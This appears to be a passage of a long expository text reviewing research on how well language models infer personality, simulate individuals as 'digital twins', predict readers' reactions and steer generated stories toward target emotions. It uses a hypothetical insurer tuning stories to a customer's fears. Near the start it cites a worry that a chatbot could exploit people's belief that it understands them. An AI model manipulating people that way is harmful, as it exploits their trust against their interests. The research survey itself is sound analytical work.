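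Asking people whether a model described them correctly doesn't help much in judging its accuracy. Participants in the Gemini study gave the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's profile equally high accuracy ratings, even though the two differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then showed them what it had inferred about their values. Its estimates agreed only moderately with a questionnaire, exaggerating how much people valued independence and understating how much they valued tradition. Thirteen of the 20 still left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues worry that a chatbot could exploit this impression, which it could do even if its inferences were wrong.

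To show that a model judges someone's personality better than they do, researchers need a standard other than the person's own ratings. Vazire used behaviour in the laboratory, and Youyou and colleagues used life outcomes. Their computer's personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than people's own ratings did. But this may not be because the scores measured personality more accurately. One of the Likes that the Cambridge researchers associated with being "liberal & artistic" was *The Daily Show*, a satirical programme about American politics. A score built from such Likes could predict someone's politics well because the Likes themselves reflect those politics.

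*Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, which studied the 108 diary-keepers, comes closer. It used the severity of each person's symptoms in a clinical interview as the standard. The models' ratings correlated 0.53 with interview severity and still helped predict it after the researchers controlled for daily self-reports. Among people with the same self-reported depression, those the models rated one standard deviation higher scored about a third of a standard deviation higher in the interview, though the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 0.07 to 0.58.

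So the diaries contained information missing from the daily ratings. But the interview came before the diaries, so the models weren't predicting the future. Interviewers also rely heavily on what people tell them, so the person's own account still shaped the standard.

A better test would use a later outcome that doesn't rest on the person's word. Suppose 2,000 volunteers hand over a year of messages and fill in a long anxiety questionnaire. A model rates their anxiety from the messages alone. The researchers lock both sets of scores away for a year, then check medical records to see who has started treatment for anxiety. Using half the volunteers, they fit the equation

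Y = a + bS + cM,

where Y is the outcome, S is the self-report and M is the model's rating. They then use the other half to compare predictions from S alone, from M alone and from both.

The model outperforms the questionnaire if the model's score predicts the outcome better than the questionnaire score does. It is a weaker result if the two scores together predict better than the questionnaire score alone, because this shows only that the model adds information. For example, if each score correlates 0.30 with the outcome and the two correlate 0.42 with each other, combining them raises the correlation with the outcome to about 0.36, even though neither score predicts better than the other.

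To avoid biasing the result, the researchers would have to remove messages that give the outcome away, such as one about booking a therapist, and check that the model adds predictive information beyond age, sex and past treatment. Using treatment as the outcome also favours the self-report, because people who think of themselves as anxious are more likely to seek treatment. The researchers should therefore use several outcomes with different biases.

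The volunteers should also forecast the outcome directly, because a questionnaire about how often Ines worries leaves out much of what she knows about her future, such as that her lease ends in March and she has nowhere to go. A model could predict the outcome more accurately than her questionnaire does but less accurately than she would.

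## Predicting one person's answers and choices

An insurer might learn from a personality score that Ines worries more than most people, but not whether she supports cancelling student debt or would lend money to her brother. To predict answers like these, researchers give a language model a persona drawn from a real person's data, often called a digital twin. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, point out that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so every twin leaves something out. How much it seems to leave out depends a good deal on how researchers score its predictions.

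### Two-hour interviews and the 85 percent figure

In the best-known study of this kind, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a program with a synthetic voice interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script from an earlier sociological project, which asked for the person's life story and then covered family, work, health, money and politics. The program also made up its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

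The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as religion, race and government spending. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To build a twin, the researchers put a participant's transcript into the prompt of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, along with notes the model had written about the person. They then gave it the survey questions and answer options and asked it to choose as that person would. They did not train the model on the participants' answers.

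People don't always give the same answer twice. In the researchers' later analysis of 150 survey questions, participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. Nobody should expect a model to match a person's answers more often than the person does, so Park and colleagues used this consistency as a retest benchmark:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model matched ÷ share of answers the person repeated.

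The twins' normalized accuracy on the survey was 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this doesn't mean they matched 85 percent of the answers.

People understandably took the figure as evidence that a model can know individuals. The researchers based each twin on one person's life story and compared it with that person's own consistency when retested, so 85 percent sounds like the share of a person that a two-hour conversation can capture. *AI Awareness* (2025) reports it as "85% fidelity on survey predictions" and doesn't mention the retest. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

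The trouble is that an uninformed guess scores far above zero on this scale. In the later analysis, giving everyone the most common answer to each question was right 59.3 percent of the time. Dividing by 79.5 gives a normalized accuracy of 75 percent for a method that uses no information about any particular participant. GPT-4o with the interview matched 65.6 percent of answers, or 83 percent after normalization. (The later analysis dropped 27 questions that the interview had asked almost word for word, which is probably why this is slightly below 85.) Measured from the uninformed guess instead of from zero, the twins covered only about a third of the distance to people's own consistency:

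(65.6 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.31.

GPT-4o did worse than the uninformed guess when it knew only a person's age, sex, race and politics, matching 56.2 percent of answers.

### The four parts of an answer

To separate knowledge of people in general from knowledge of one person, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, divide every answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

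Take Ines's sadness rating of 9 for the quarrel over debt, which the average reader rates 5. Suppose she gives it 7 next month, and her ratings would average 8 if she could keep coming back to it fresh. Since she tends to rate scenes a point low, her two ratings are

9 = 5 − 1 + 4 + 1

7 = 5 − 1 + 4 − 1.

The 5 is the item mean, the average answer to this question. The −1 is the person signal, Ines's general tendency to give low ratings. The 4 is the person-by-item signal, the stable part of her reaction to this scene, which comes from her father's debts. The last number is noise, such as a passing mood.

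The person signal is almost useless for emotional targeting because it is the same for every scene. Knowing that Ines rates everything a point low doesn't help the insurer choose between a scene with a hospital bed and one with a drawer of bills. The insurer needs the person-by-item signal to choose a scene for her.

Common ways of scoring predictions can hide whether a model has found any of this signal. Many researchers measure how close a prediction comes, so an error of two points on a ten-point scale counts as 80 percent accuracy. If readers' ratings of the quarrel differ from their mean of 5 by two points on average, guessing 5 for everybody is 80 percent accurate. If each reader's rating shifts by one point from month to month, readers are 90 percent consistent with themselves. The constant guess is then 89 percent as accurate as the readers themselves, although it contains no information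 about how they differ.

Correlations can mislead in the same way. The dog's death, the birthday party and the quarrel had average ratings of 8, 2 and 5, and Ines rated them 7, 1 and 9. The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.72, mainly because nearly everyone, including Ines, finds a dog's death sadder than a party.

Park and colleagues' personality results have this problem. They correlated predicted and actual scores across each person's five traits, and in their later analysis the best twins reached a correlation of 0.86. But twins given only a person's age, sex, race and politics reached 0.73, even though their predictions were no more accurate on average than assigning everyone the sample's average scores. Studies of diaries and Facebook posts found much lower correlations, but they compared different people on the same trait, which is a harder test.

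Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favoured using language models in place of human participants. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean (the average answer to each question) would have predicted those answers.

To correct for this, they subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, correlate the differences across all people and questions, and square the result. This de-meaned R² is the share of the variation in people's departures from the average that the predictions can account for, so predicting the item mean for everyone would account for none of it.

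### Twins built from 500 answers

Much of the evidence comes from a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The last of four rounds repeated 88 earlier questions, so a model's accuracy can be compared with how consistently the participants answered the same questions twice.

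For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the studies, meaning that they published the outcomes they would measure and the main scoring methods in advance. Each person's twin answered the same questions. The twin was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the person's full record of earlier answers in its prompt.

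Random answers were 62.9 percent accurate when accuracy was measured by closeness. The model reached 73.4 percent with no information about the person, 74.6 percent with 14 demographic facts and 74.8 percent with the full record. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant, so the hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and preferences in the full record added almost nothing by this measure.

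The full record looks more useful when the researchers correlate twins' answers with people's answers separately for each question, which removes the advantage of knowing the average answer. The average correlation was 0.08 with no personal information, 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full record. The extra answers therefore helped the model distinguish between individuals, but not by much. If scores follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.197 put two random people in the right order about 56 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

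Ahn and colleagues rescored these predictions and those from three other datasets. One was Twin-2K-500 itself, where the twins predicted answers from the original survey. The others were a 2016 American election survey and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The item mean in the table comes from other participants' answers to the same question.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
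|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. The comparison somewhat favors the item mean, which is calculated from real answers, while the model had to predict the average answer. But errors in the predicted average explain little of the low R². Removing them from the predictions for Peng and colleagues' studies raises R² only from 4.4 to 5.7 percent.

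Ahn and colleagues tested whether the twins' predictions were specific to the people they modeled by shuffling the predictions among participants in those studies 10,000 times. R² never rose above 0.04 percent, so the original 4.4 percent reflects real information about individuals, though only a small amount.

Most of what the twins missed was predictable in principle. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61.2 percent of the variation in their departures from the average was stable. The remaining 38.8 percent was noise. The person signal made up 6.4 points of the stable part, and the person-by-item signal, which reflects how a person responds to particular questions, made up 54.8 points.

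The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the person-by-item signal. They didn't recover all of it because they contained noise too.

A person's earlier answer to the same question is a very strong baseline. If Ines had already read the drawer story, her first reaction would be an excellent guide to her second, but the insurer wants to predict her reaction before she reads it. The fair comparison would be with Ines's own forecast of how a new story will affect her. These studies didn't ask participants to forecast their answers, so although they show that the twins miss a great deal that is stable about people, they don't show that people could have predicted it better.

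The twins did much better on policy questions than on others. On the ten questions in Twin-2K-500 that asked whether participants supported various policies, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation in people's departures from the average, out of 55.7 points of stable person-by-item signal, or roughly a quarter. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4 points out of 49.7, or less than a hundredth. The stable signal was about as large in both sets, so a lack of stable answers doesn't explain the twins' poor results outside the policy task.

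This is likely because the personas included political party and ideology, which are obviously relevant to policies. Ahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the personas lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it. The election survey shows a similar pattern. Most of the model's success came from questions about party and ideology, and almost none came from a question about patriotism.

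None of this directly measures reactions to fiction. Readers may agree more or less about stories than about policies, and the share of noise may also differ. But if the pattern carries over, the insurer would learn more about Ines's reaction to the drawer of bills from one message about her father's debts than from a long personality questionnaire.

### Choices in games and dilemmas

Choices have been harder to predict than attitudes. In one of Park and colleagues' games, the participant decides how to split five dollars with a stranger, who has no say. In another, four people each choose how much of their own money to put into a common fund, which the researchers double and divide equally among the four.

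The researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1. People's own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Even in the later analysis, which used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, twins had an error of 0.29 with interview and survey data and 0.27 with only demographics. The two hours of interviewing made no measurable difference. The twins also made the choice that earned the most money more often than people did.

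*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested choices between competing values. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten questions about their lives, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Participants typed their answers, and the interview took about an hour. They then responded to 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, most of them multiple choice.

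GPT-5 predicted 40.0 percent of these responses correctly after reading the full interview, and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7 percent of the time. With only 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. The study also didn't collect a second round of answers, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

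The follow-up questions helped GPT-5 guess people's Myers-Briggs types. With two guesses per person, it was right for 15 of the 46 people when it read only the ten main questions and their answers, and for 25 when it also read the follow-ups. That result is shaky, because people reported their own types and some gave two. GPT-5's match with their Big Five scores barely changed, and the follow-ups improved the predictions of people's decisions by only half a percentage point.

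Su and colleagues conclude that interviews like theirs reveal traits but not the rules people use to settle particular conflicts. For example, someone can say loyalty matters to her without having decided what she would do if a loyal friend stole from their employer. Similarly, the insurer could be right that Ines is anxious and still not know what she would do if she received a frightening letter.

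### Missing information

Defenders of digital twins can reply that the personas left out information the model needed. Su and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of GPT-5's mistakes. For 85 percent, Claude found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had overlooked a useful passage, failed to connect several passages or drawn the wrong conclusion from one.

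Claude also read the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions, because an auditor that knows the right answer may see clues that no one could have spotted beforehand. It found relevant evidence for 52 percent of person-question pairs. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured was the person's real choice only 35 percent of the time, while the majority answer was right 48 percent of the time, so most of the relevant passages were of little use for prediction. No human checked these labels, though a second AI model from another company reached similar conclusions.

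Park and colleagues' interviews contained much more of what their survey asked about. Claude found that a transcript stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and at least implied it for about four in ten. For example, one participant had been on disability for 17 years, so they probably didn't have a supervisor at work. Twins built from interviews had the biggest advantage over twins built from survey answers on questions where transcripts often stated the answer. For the economic games, where personal information didn't help at all, Claude found a basis for inferring someone's choice only 5.5 percent of the time.

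The relevance of the information given to a twin seems to matter more than its length. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, the twins' survey accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7 percent. Adding the person's other survey answers to the interview raised accuracy by about three points. Some of those answers were to closely related questions. For example, a twin predicting someone's view of sex before marriage was given that person's view of sex between young teenagers.

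### Using the information badly

Another reply is that the personas held enough information but the models used it poorly. Ahn and colleagues tested how much more a simple statistical method, ridge regression, could extract from the same records. Ridge regression predicts an answer by giving each fact in a person's record a weight. They fitted the weights to some participants' answers to a question, then predicted the answers of other participants.

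The regression's de-meaned R² was 9.0 percent in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4 and 5.3 percent for the language models. So the records held at least two or three times as much usable information as the models had extracted. But the regression had the advantage of being fitted to hundreds of other people's records and their answers to the same question. A language model has to predict without those answers whether, for example, anxious people are more likely to share a certain article, while the regression can estimate this from the data. Even 15.4 percent is only about a quarter of the 61.2 percent that was stable.

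Better instructions haven't closed the gap. In Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, asking the model to reason step by step didn't help reliably. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) compares several other ways of processing people's survey records with pasting the full record into the prompt of a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. The test used 600 cases from Twin-2K-500 and scored each method against the answers from both survey rounds. None of the other methods that read the full record outscored pasting in both rounds.

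Fine-tuning a model on human answers can make it worse at predicting individuals' answers. Models usually give answers that are too similar across people. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the spread of GPT-4.1's answers to a typical question was 63 percent of the human spread, and fine-tuning raised it to 93 percent. But the person-by-item signal that the twins recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning lowered it from 5.7 points to 0.5. A company that judged its twins by how lifelike and varied they seemed could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had improved them.

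Park and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained a model on the same questions whose answers they wanted to predict. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy for new people rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, the best result in their study. Fine-tuning with demographics instead of the interviews and surveys yielded only 62.2 percent, so the personal information accounted for most of the model's success.

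SocSci210 helps explain the difference. A model fine-tuned on 170 of its studies had a de-meaned R² of 7.6 percent on those studies but only 0.7 percent on 40 studies it hadn't seen. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, scored 1.8 percent on the unseen studies. The fine-tuned model had learned how people respond to particular questions, which didn't help it with new ones.

### Older models

The models in Ahn and colleagues' main results are old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-3 dates from 2020. Ahn and colleagues also scored twins built with GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro in Peng and colleagues' studies. These twins had a de-meaned R² of between 2.2 and 3.4 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for GPT-4.1 at the same default settings. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3 Pro did not improve predictions on these questions.

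The strongest evidence for newer models comes from Park and colleagues' revised paper, which repeats their test with Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given both the interview and the person's other survey answers matched 72.8 percent of the person's answers on the General Social Survey. Guessing the most common answer matched 59.3 percent, and people matched their own answers 79.5 percent of the time, so the twins closed about two thirds of the gap. Twins given only the interview matched 69.4 percent, which closed half of it.

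Park and colleagues also compared these twins with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins with interview and survey data matched the generic simulation's answers 64 percent of the time and those of the person they modeled 73 percent of the time. Twins with only demographics matched the generic simulation 75 percent of the time and the person 61 percent. So a recent model with enough relevant data can do considerably more than repeat what most people would say, at least about social attitudes and the facts of someone's life.

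This result is better than any in Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, but the studies differ in more than the model. The General Social Survey has many related questions about subjects people readily discuss in an interview, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used new situations. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because one is based on exact matches and the other on departures from the average.

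In Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have improved on GPT-4o mostly through better guesses about people in general. It beat GPT-4o by 4.2 percentage points when both models had only demographics, and by 3.9 points when both had the interview. Using the interview instead of demographics raised GPT-4o's score by 9.4 points and Claude's by 9.0. With survey answers added to the interview, the gains over demographics alone were 12.1 points for GPT-4o and 12.4 for Claude. The researchers used different prompts for the two models, so small differences mean little, but Claude doesn't seem to have made better use of the same personal information.

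An insurer that wants to know how Ines will react to the drawer of bills could therefore gain more from better data than from a better model. The most useful data might be other people's reactions to the same story. If the insurer sent it to several thousand customers whose messages it already held, it could learn which facts about a person go with dread and which go with irritation, and use that to predict Ines's reaction. Judging by SocSci210, it might have to collect new reactions for each new story.

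## Predicting and planning how readers respond to a story

The insurer has to record several thousand customers' reactions to the drawer story before it can learn from them. A single rating at the end doesn't show when each reader reacted. A reader who gives the story 7 out of 10 for dread may have felt uneasy from the first line, or only when the woman opened the last envelope, and whoever revises the story needs to know which. Researchers therefore try to measure a reader-response trajectory, the sequence of a reader's reactions, such as suspense or amusement, as a story unfolds.

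### Ratings and reading behaviour

The most direct method is to cut a story into passages and ask readers for a rating after each one. In 2015 Lehne, Koelsch and colleagues had 23 people read a shortened version of E. T. A. Hoffmann's horror story "The Sandman" in 65 passages and rate the suspense after each one.

In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) asked people how suspenseful a story was so far, and told them to report the suspense they felt, not how suspenseful they thought a passage was meant to be. The wording matters because someone can recognise a cliffhanger without caring what happens next.

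Readers disagree a lot, so researchers usually average the ratings of several people, but the average can differ from every individual reader's response. If half the readers are most afraid at the second passage and half at the fifth, the average shows two smaller peaks, although every reader had one sharp peak.

Ratings are also expensive, and stopping after every paragraph may change how a story feels. Websites can instead record what readers do. *Modeling Story Expectations to Understand Engagement* (Fong and Gui, 2024) uses the number of reads, votes and comments for 30,258 chapters from 1,735 books on Wattpad, a website where people publish and read stories chapter by chapter. The continue-to-read rate is the next chapter's reads divided by the current chapter's reads, so if 400 people open chapter 3 and 300 open chapter 4, the rate is 75 percent. The paper also measures votes per read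 and comments per read.

These numbers are easy to collect but ambiguous. In one case a chapter had 31 times as many reads as the one before it, which can't come from people reading on. Fong, Gui and Yang (2024), in *Modeling Story Expectations*, dropped the continue-to-read rate when they revised the study in May 2026, because re-uploading a chapter resets its count. Even an accurate count doesn't show which emotion kept people reading, or what any one of them felt.

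### Expectation, uncertainty and surprise

Fong and Gui started from the idea that readers respond to what they expect as well as to what they have read. Wattpad has no record of its readers' expectations, so the researchers used a language model to approximate them. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, a summary of the previous chapters and the full text of the current one, and had it outline the rest of the book ten times. They scored each outline on features such as how positive or negative its emotions were, then calculated

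expectation = the mean score of the imagined outlines

uncertainty = the variance of those scores

surprise = (expectation after this chapter − expectation after the previous one)².

Suppose the woman in the drawer story has just let herself into her father's kitchen. A model generates four continuations, which score 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The expectation is 3 and the uncertainty is 0.5. Then she opens the drawer, and four new continuations score 1, 1, 2 and 2. The expectation drops to 1.5 and the uncertainty to 0.25. The surprise is (1.5 − 3)², or 2.25.

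Fong and Gui report that these measures increased the explanatory power of existing text features by 31 percent on average, but the absolute gains were small. Chapter number and length explained 1.66 percent of the variation in how often readers voted. Adding the emotional tone of the text raised this to 2.44 percent, a gain of 0.78 percentage points. Adding expectation, uncertainty and surprise raised it to 2.79 percent, a further gain of 0.35 points, or about 45 percent of the gain from tone. The 31 percent is the average of nine such comparisons, in which the largest gain from the three measures was 1.6 percentage points. Expectation accounted for most of the improvement.

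The method also assumes that the plots a model generates resemble what readers expect. Fong and colleagues tested this in their revision with 263 people, each of whom read two short stories. After each chapter, readers divided 100 points among five levels of emotional tone according to how likely they thought each was in the next chapter, then did the same for emotional energy. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 50 continuations of every chapter and compared the expectations derived from these with the readers'.

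When the model predicted a tone one point higher, readers expected a tone 0.57 points higher on average, and the equivalent increase for energy was 0.56 points. The model's predictions explained 37 percent of the variation between chapters in the tone readers expected and 30 percent of the variation in the energy they expected.

The model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to readers' uncertainty, probably because its continuations were too similar. That casts doubt on the uncertainty scores in the Wattpad study, which came from an older model and only ten outlines. The model's predictions matched readers' expectations better when the researchers asked it directly for the probability of each outcome, as they had asked the readers, than when they had it write continuations.

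There is also a little evidence that models and people have trouble predicting the same passages. In *can language models predict the next twist in a story* (Underwood, 2024), the literary scholar Ted Underwood describes reading two novels he didn't know in passages of roughly 900 words and guessing what would come next. His guesses tended to go wrong in the same places as a model's, with a correlation of 0.41 over 51 passages. He was the only reader, so the result doesn't show how much readers differ.

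The evidence is less clear about which expectations keep people interested. In the survey, readers who expected a more energetic next chapter were more eager to continue. Each extra point of expected energy was associated with a 7.5-percentage-point rise in the share who chose to read an optional third chapter. But on the reading platform, chapters received fewer votes and comments when the model predicted a more energetic next chapter. Both results could be true, since voting isn't the same as reading on and people on the platform choose their own books. A company could easily be wrong to treat either as a general rule about readers.

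### Do models find the same passages suspenseful?

*Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (Wilmot and Keller, 2020) uses a model's predictions to calculate suspense, defined as how much a reader's uncertainty about the story is about to fall. The best version of this method came close to human accuracy in matching people's sentence-by-sentence suspense ratings.

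Asking a chatbot for a rating is simpler. Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, did this with the texts from four psychology experiments, including the one that used "The Sandman". The others used scenes from a James Bond novel, American and Hungarian short stories, and a story in 12 passages that builds to a climax and then resolves. The models, among them Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, received nearly the same instructions as the original participants. When a story came in several passages, the models received them one at a time, without access to later passages.

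The models did best when the researchers counted only whether a rating was above or below the midpoint of the scale. Readers had rated every version of the Bond scenes above the midpoint, so the nine models in the published comparison, which were right every time, did no better on these scenes than a program that always answered "suspenseful". On the other three sets of texts, the best models agreed with readers on 78 to 100 percent of the passages.

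The models were much worse at judging how suspenseful a passage was. They usually got the direction right when suspense kept rising or falling, but they were considerably less reliable at the points where it changed direction, which a writer needs to find when revising a story.

The models also missed passages that are suspenseful only because of what came before. An envelope on a kitchen table, for example, creates suspense only if the reader already suspects what is in it. Adding "in relation to the storyline so far" to the question made no real difference. When the researchers altered the texts to raise or lower the suspense, the models' ratings barely changed.

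These models are now old, and newer ones seem to follow a story better. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rate "The Sandman" in the original 65 passages, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the readers' average. When the model rated the story only at every fourth break, the correlation fell to between 0.43 and 0.66, depending on where those breaks were.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with readers' ratings over a whole story and still be wrong about many individual passages. In 20 other stories, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with readers about whether suspense had risen or fallen since the previous passage only 66 percent of the time. Without access to its own earlier ratings, it agreed 52 percent of the time.

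### Predicting what one person finds funny

Agreement with the average reader is weak evidence that a model could predict Ines's reactions. Yeomans, Shah, Mullainathan and Kleinberg (2019), in *Making Sense of Recommendations*, tested predictions about individuals. They recruited people who knew each other, including friends and married couples, and had them rate the same jokes. Each person saw a few of the other's ratings and predicted the rest.

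A simple recommender system was given the same task and the same few ratings. It used statistical patterns in how other people had rated the jokes, without access to their text. It predicted people's ratings more accurately than their friends and spouses did. People still preferred to rely on human recommendations, partly because they found them easier to understand.

A system of this kind can use a formula such as

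predicted rating = item mean + w × (rating of a similar item − mean of that item),

where w is a weight estimated from people who have rated both items. If people who like one joke about dentists more than average usually like another one too, w is large. If the ratings of two jokes are unrelated, w is zero and the system predicts the average.

Suppose readers rate the quarrel over a household debt 5 for sadness on average, and Ines would rate it about 8 over many readings. She has already rated an eviction scene 9, which is 4 points above that scene's average of 5. If w is 0.6, the system predicts that she will rate the quarrel 5 + 0.6 × 4, or 7.4. If the system instead knows only that Ines is an anxious person, and that equally anxious people rate the quarrel 0.4 points above average, it predicts 5.4. These numbers are invented, but there is a general reason to expect a difference like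 this between the two predictions.

An anxiety score adds up someone's reactions to many situations, so anything unusual about her feelings toward debt mostly disappears in the total. Her rating of the eviction still reflects those feelings, because both scenes upset her for the same reason. The rating therefore captures some of the person-by-item signal that a general description leaves out, and the system can use it without knowing about her father's debts.

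Ines's sister, by contrast, may know that Ines has a dry sense of humour, but still has to guess whether she will find a particular joke about a dentist funny. The recommender has ratings from many people who have already heard the joke. It can also learn which jokes most people like, and some of its advantage over friends and spouses may come from that alone.

The method cannot predict anything about an item until somebody has rated it, and a story written this morning for Ines has no ratings. A language model might help by finding older, rated scenes that resemble the new one, but it would have to recognise that an eviction and a drawer of bills are alike in the way that matters to her.

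### Writing toward a chosen reaction

So far, the task has been to predict the effect of existing text. A system that writes for effect has to start with the intended reaction and find words that produce it. One approach is to use devices that work on most readers. Xie and Riedl (2024), in *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, had 90 people compare pairs of generated stories in which only one story contained clues that the protagonist was about to fail. Readers found the version with clues more suspenseful 57.9 percent of the time and the version without them 10.9 percent; the rest were ties.

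A story can't keep raising the tension, though. When Li and colleagues had an ordinary language model continue a stand-up routine, it put a punchline in nearly every passage, whereas the comedian had used some passages to set up the next joke. Their system, published in November 2026, is designed to reproduce the rise and fall of human-written stories. It uses three language models and works with either suspense or humour, on a scale from 0 to 100.

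The steering model predicts how suspenseful the story would be after its next passage if it developed as human-written stories do. This prediction becomes the target for that passage. To build the model, the researchers cut 1,733 short stories, most of them fables, into passages and had GPT-5.4 mini rate the suspense after each one. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on most of the stories to predict the next rating from the text and the current rating. They did the same for humour with 4,012 clips of stand-up comedy.

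The writer model, either GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-27B, receives the story so far and the target, and drafts six versions of the next passage. The measuring model, GPT-5.4 mini, then reads each draft after the story so far and estimates how suspenseful readers would find it. The system keeps the draft whose score is closest to the target:

n* = argmin |rₙ − h|, for n = 1, …, 6.

Here h is the target, rₙ is the score of draft n, and argmin means the value of n that makes the difference smallest.

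Suppose the drawer story scores 48 for suspense and the steering model sets a target of 70. The six drafts score 52, 58, 64, 73, 81 and 90. The system keeps the fourth because it is closest to the target, and rejects the most suspenseful draft because 90 is too high for this point in the story. The steering model then uses the story's new score of 73 to set the next target. If the next target is 45, the writer model might have the woman open an envelope and find it empty.

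Li and colleagues separate the steps because a short series of numbers is easier to learn than the full text of a story. They also fine-tuned Qwen directly on the text of the human stories. This brought its suspense trajectories even closer to the human ones, but another model's rating of its stories' coherence fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5.

In another version, the measuring model lists the questions a reader is likely to have instead of giving a number, and the steering model decides whether the next passage should answer them. In one story, a girl on a crowded bus offers her seat to a woman with a baby. Without steering, GPT-5.5 had the woman sit down at once. With steering, it had her hesitate while the bus lurched forward, leaving open whether she would take the seat, as the human author had.

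A user could also set different targets for the same material. In one demonstration, a worm who lives in an apple fails to wave to his toy friends, and they go looking for him. The system wrote three versions, all ending with the worm safe. In one, suspense falls to 12 and then jumps to 86 just before the end. In another, it stays around 80 for two passages before falling. An insurer could use the same method to make dread peak just before the paragraph about life insurance.

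### How close the system gets

Li and colleagues tested the system by giving it the openings of human-written stories and comparing its continuations with the originals. The system wrote ten continuations of each opening, and they counted only the one whose trajectory was closest to the original's. The trajectory error is the average distance between that continuation's scores and the original's, in points out of 100.

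| Text | Writer model | Error without steering | Error with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | GPT-5.5 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 35% |
| Humour | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.0 | 7.0 | 22% |
| Suspense | GPT-5.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 14% |
| Suspense | Qwen3.5-27B | 8.3 | 7.3 | 12% |

The stories GPT-5.5 wrote remained about as coherent as before. The gains are substantial for humour but only about one point out of 100 for suspense.

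Counting only the best of ten attempts rewards variety. If the true score is 60, ten guesses of 55 give an error of 5, but ten guesses scattered between 10 and 100 may include a 60, for an error of 0. When simply asked to predict the next suspense score, GPT-5.5 had an error of 7.1 points, compared with 4.8 for adding a random change taken from another story and 2.5 for the steering model. GPT-5.5 may have had a larger error than the random changes partly because it kept giving similar answers.

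A bigger problem with the main results is that GPT-5.4 mini both picks the winning draft and grades the finished story. Choosing drafts it scores near the target will tend to lower the error even if readers notice no difference. For humour with GPT-5.5, choosing among six drafts cut the error from 14.9 to 11.5 even when the writer model was not given the target. Giving it the target without choosing among drafts cut the error to 13.2, and doing both cut it to 9.7.

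The whole approach therefore depends on how well GPT-5.4 mini stands in for readers. Ten people rated each story in a set, passage by passage, and the model's scores correlated with their average ratings at 0.87 for suspense and 0.83 for humour. But when the model scored two passages less than 10 points apart, the scores did not reliably show which one readers would rate higher.

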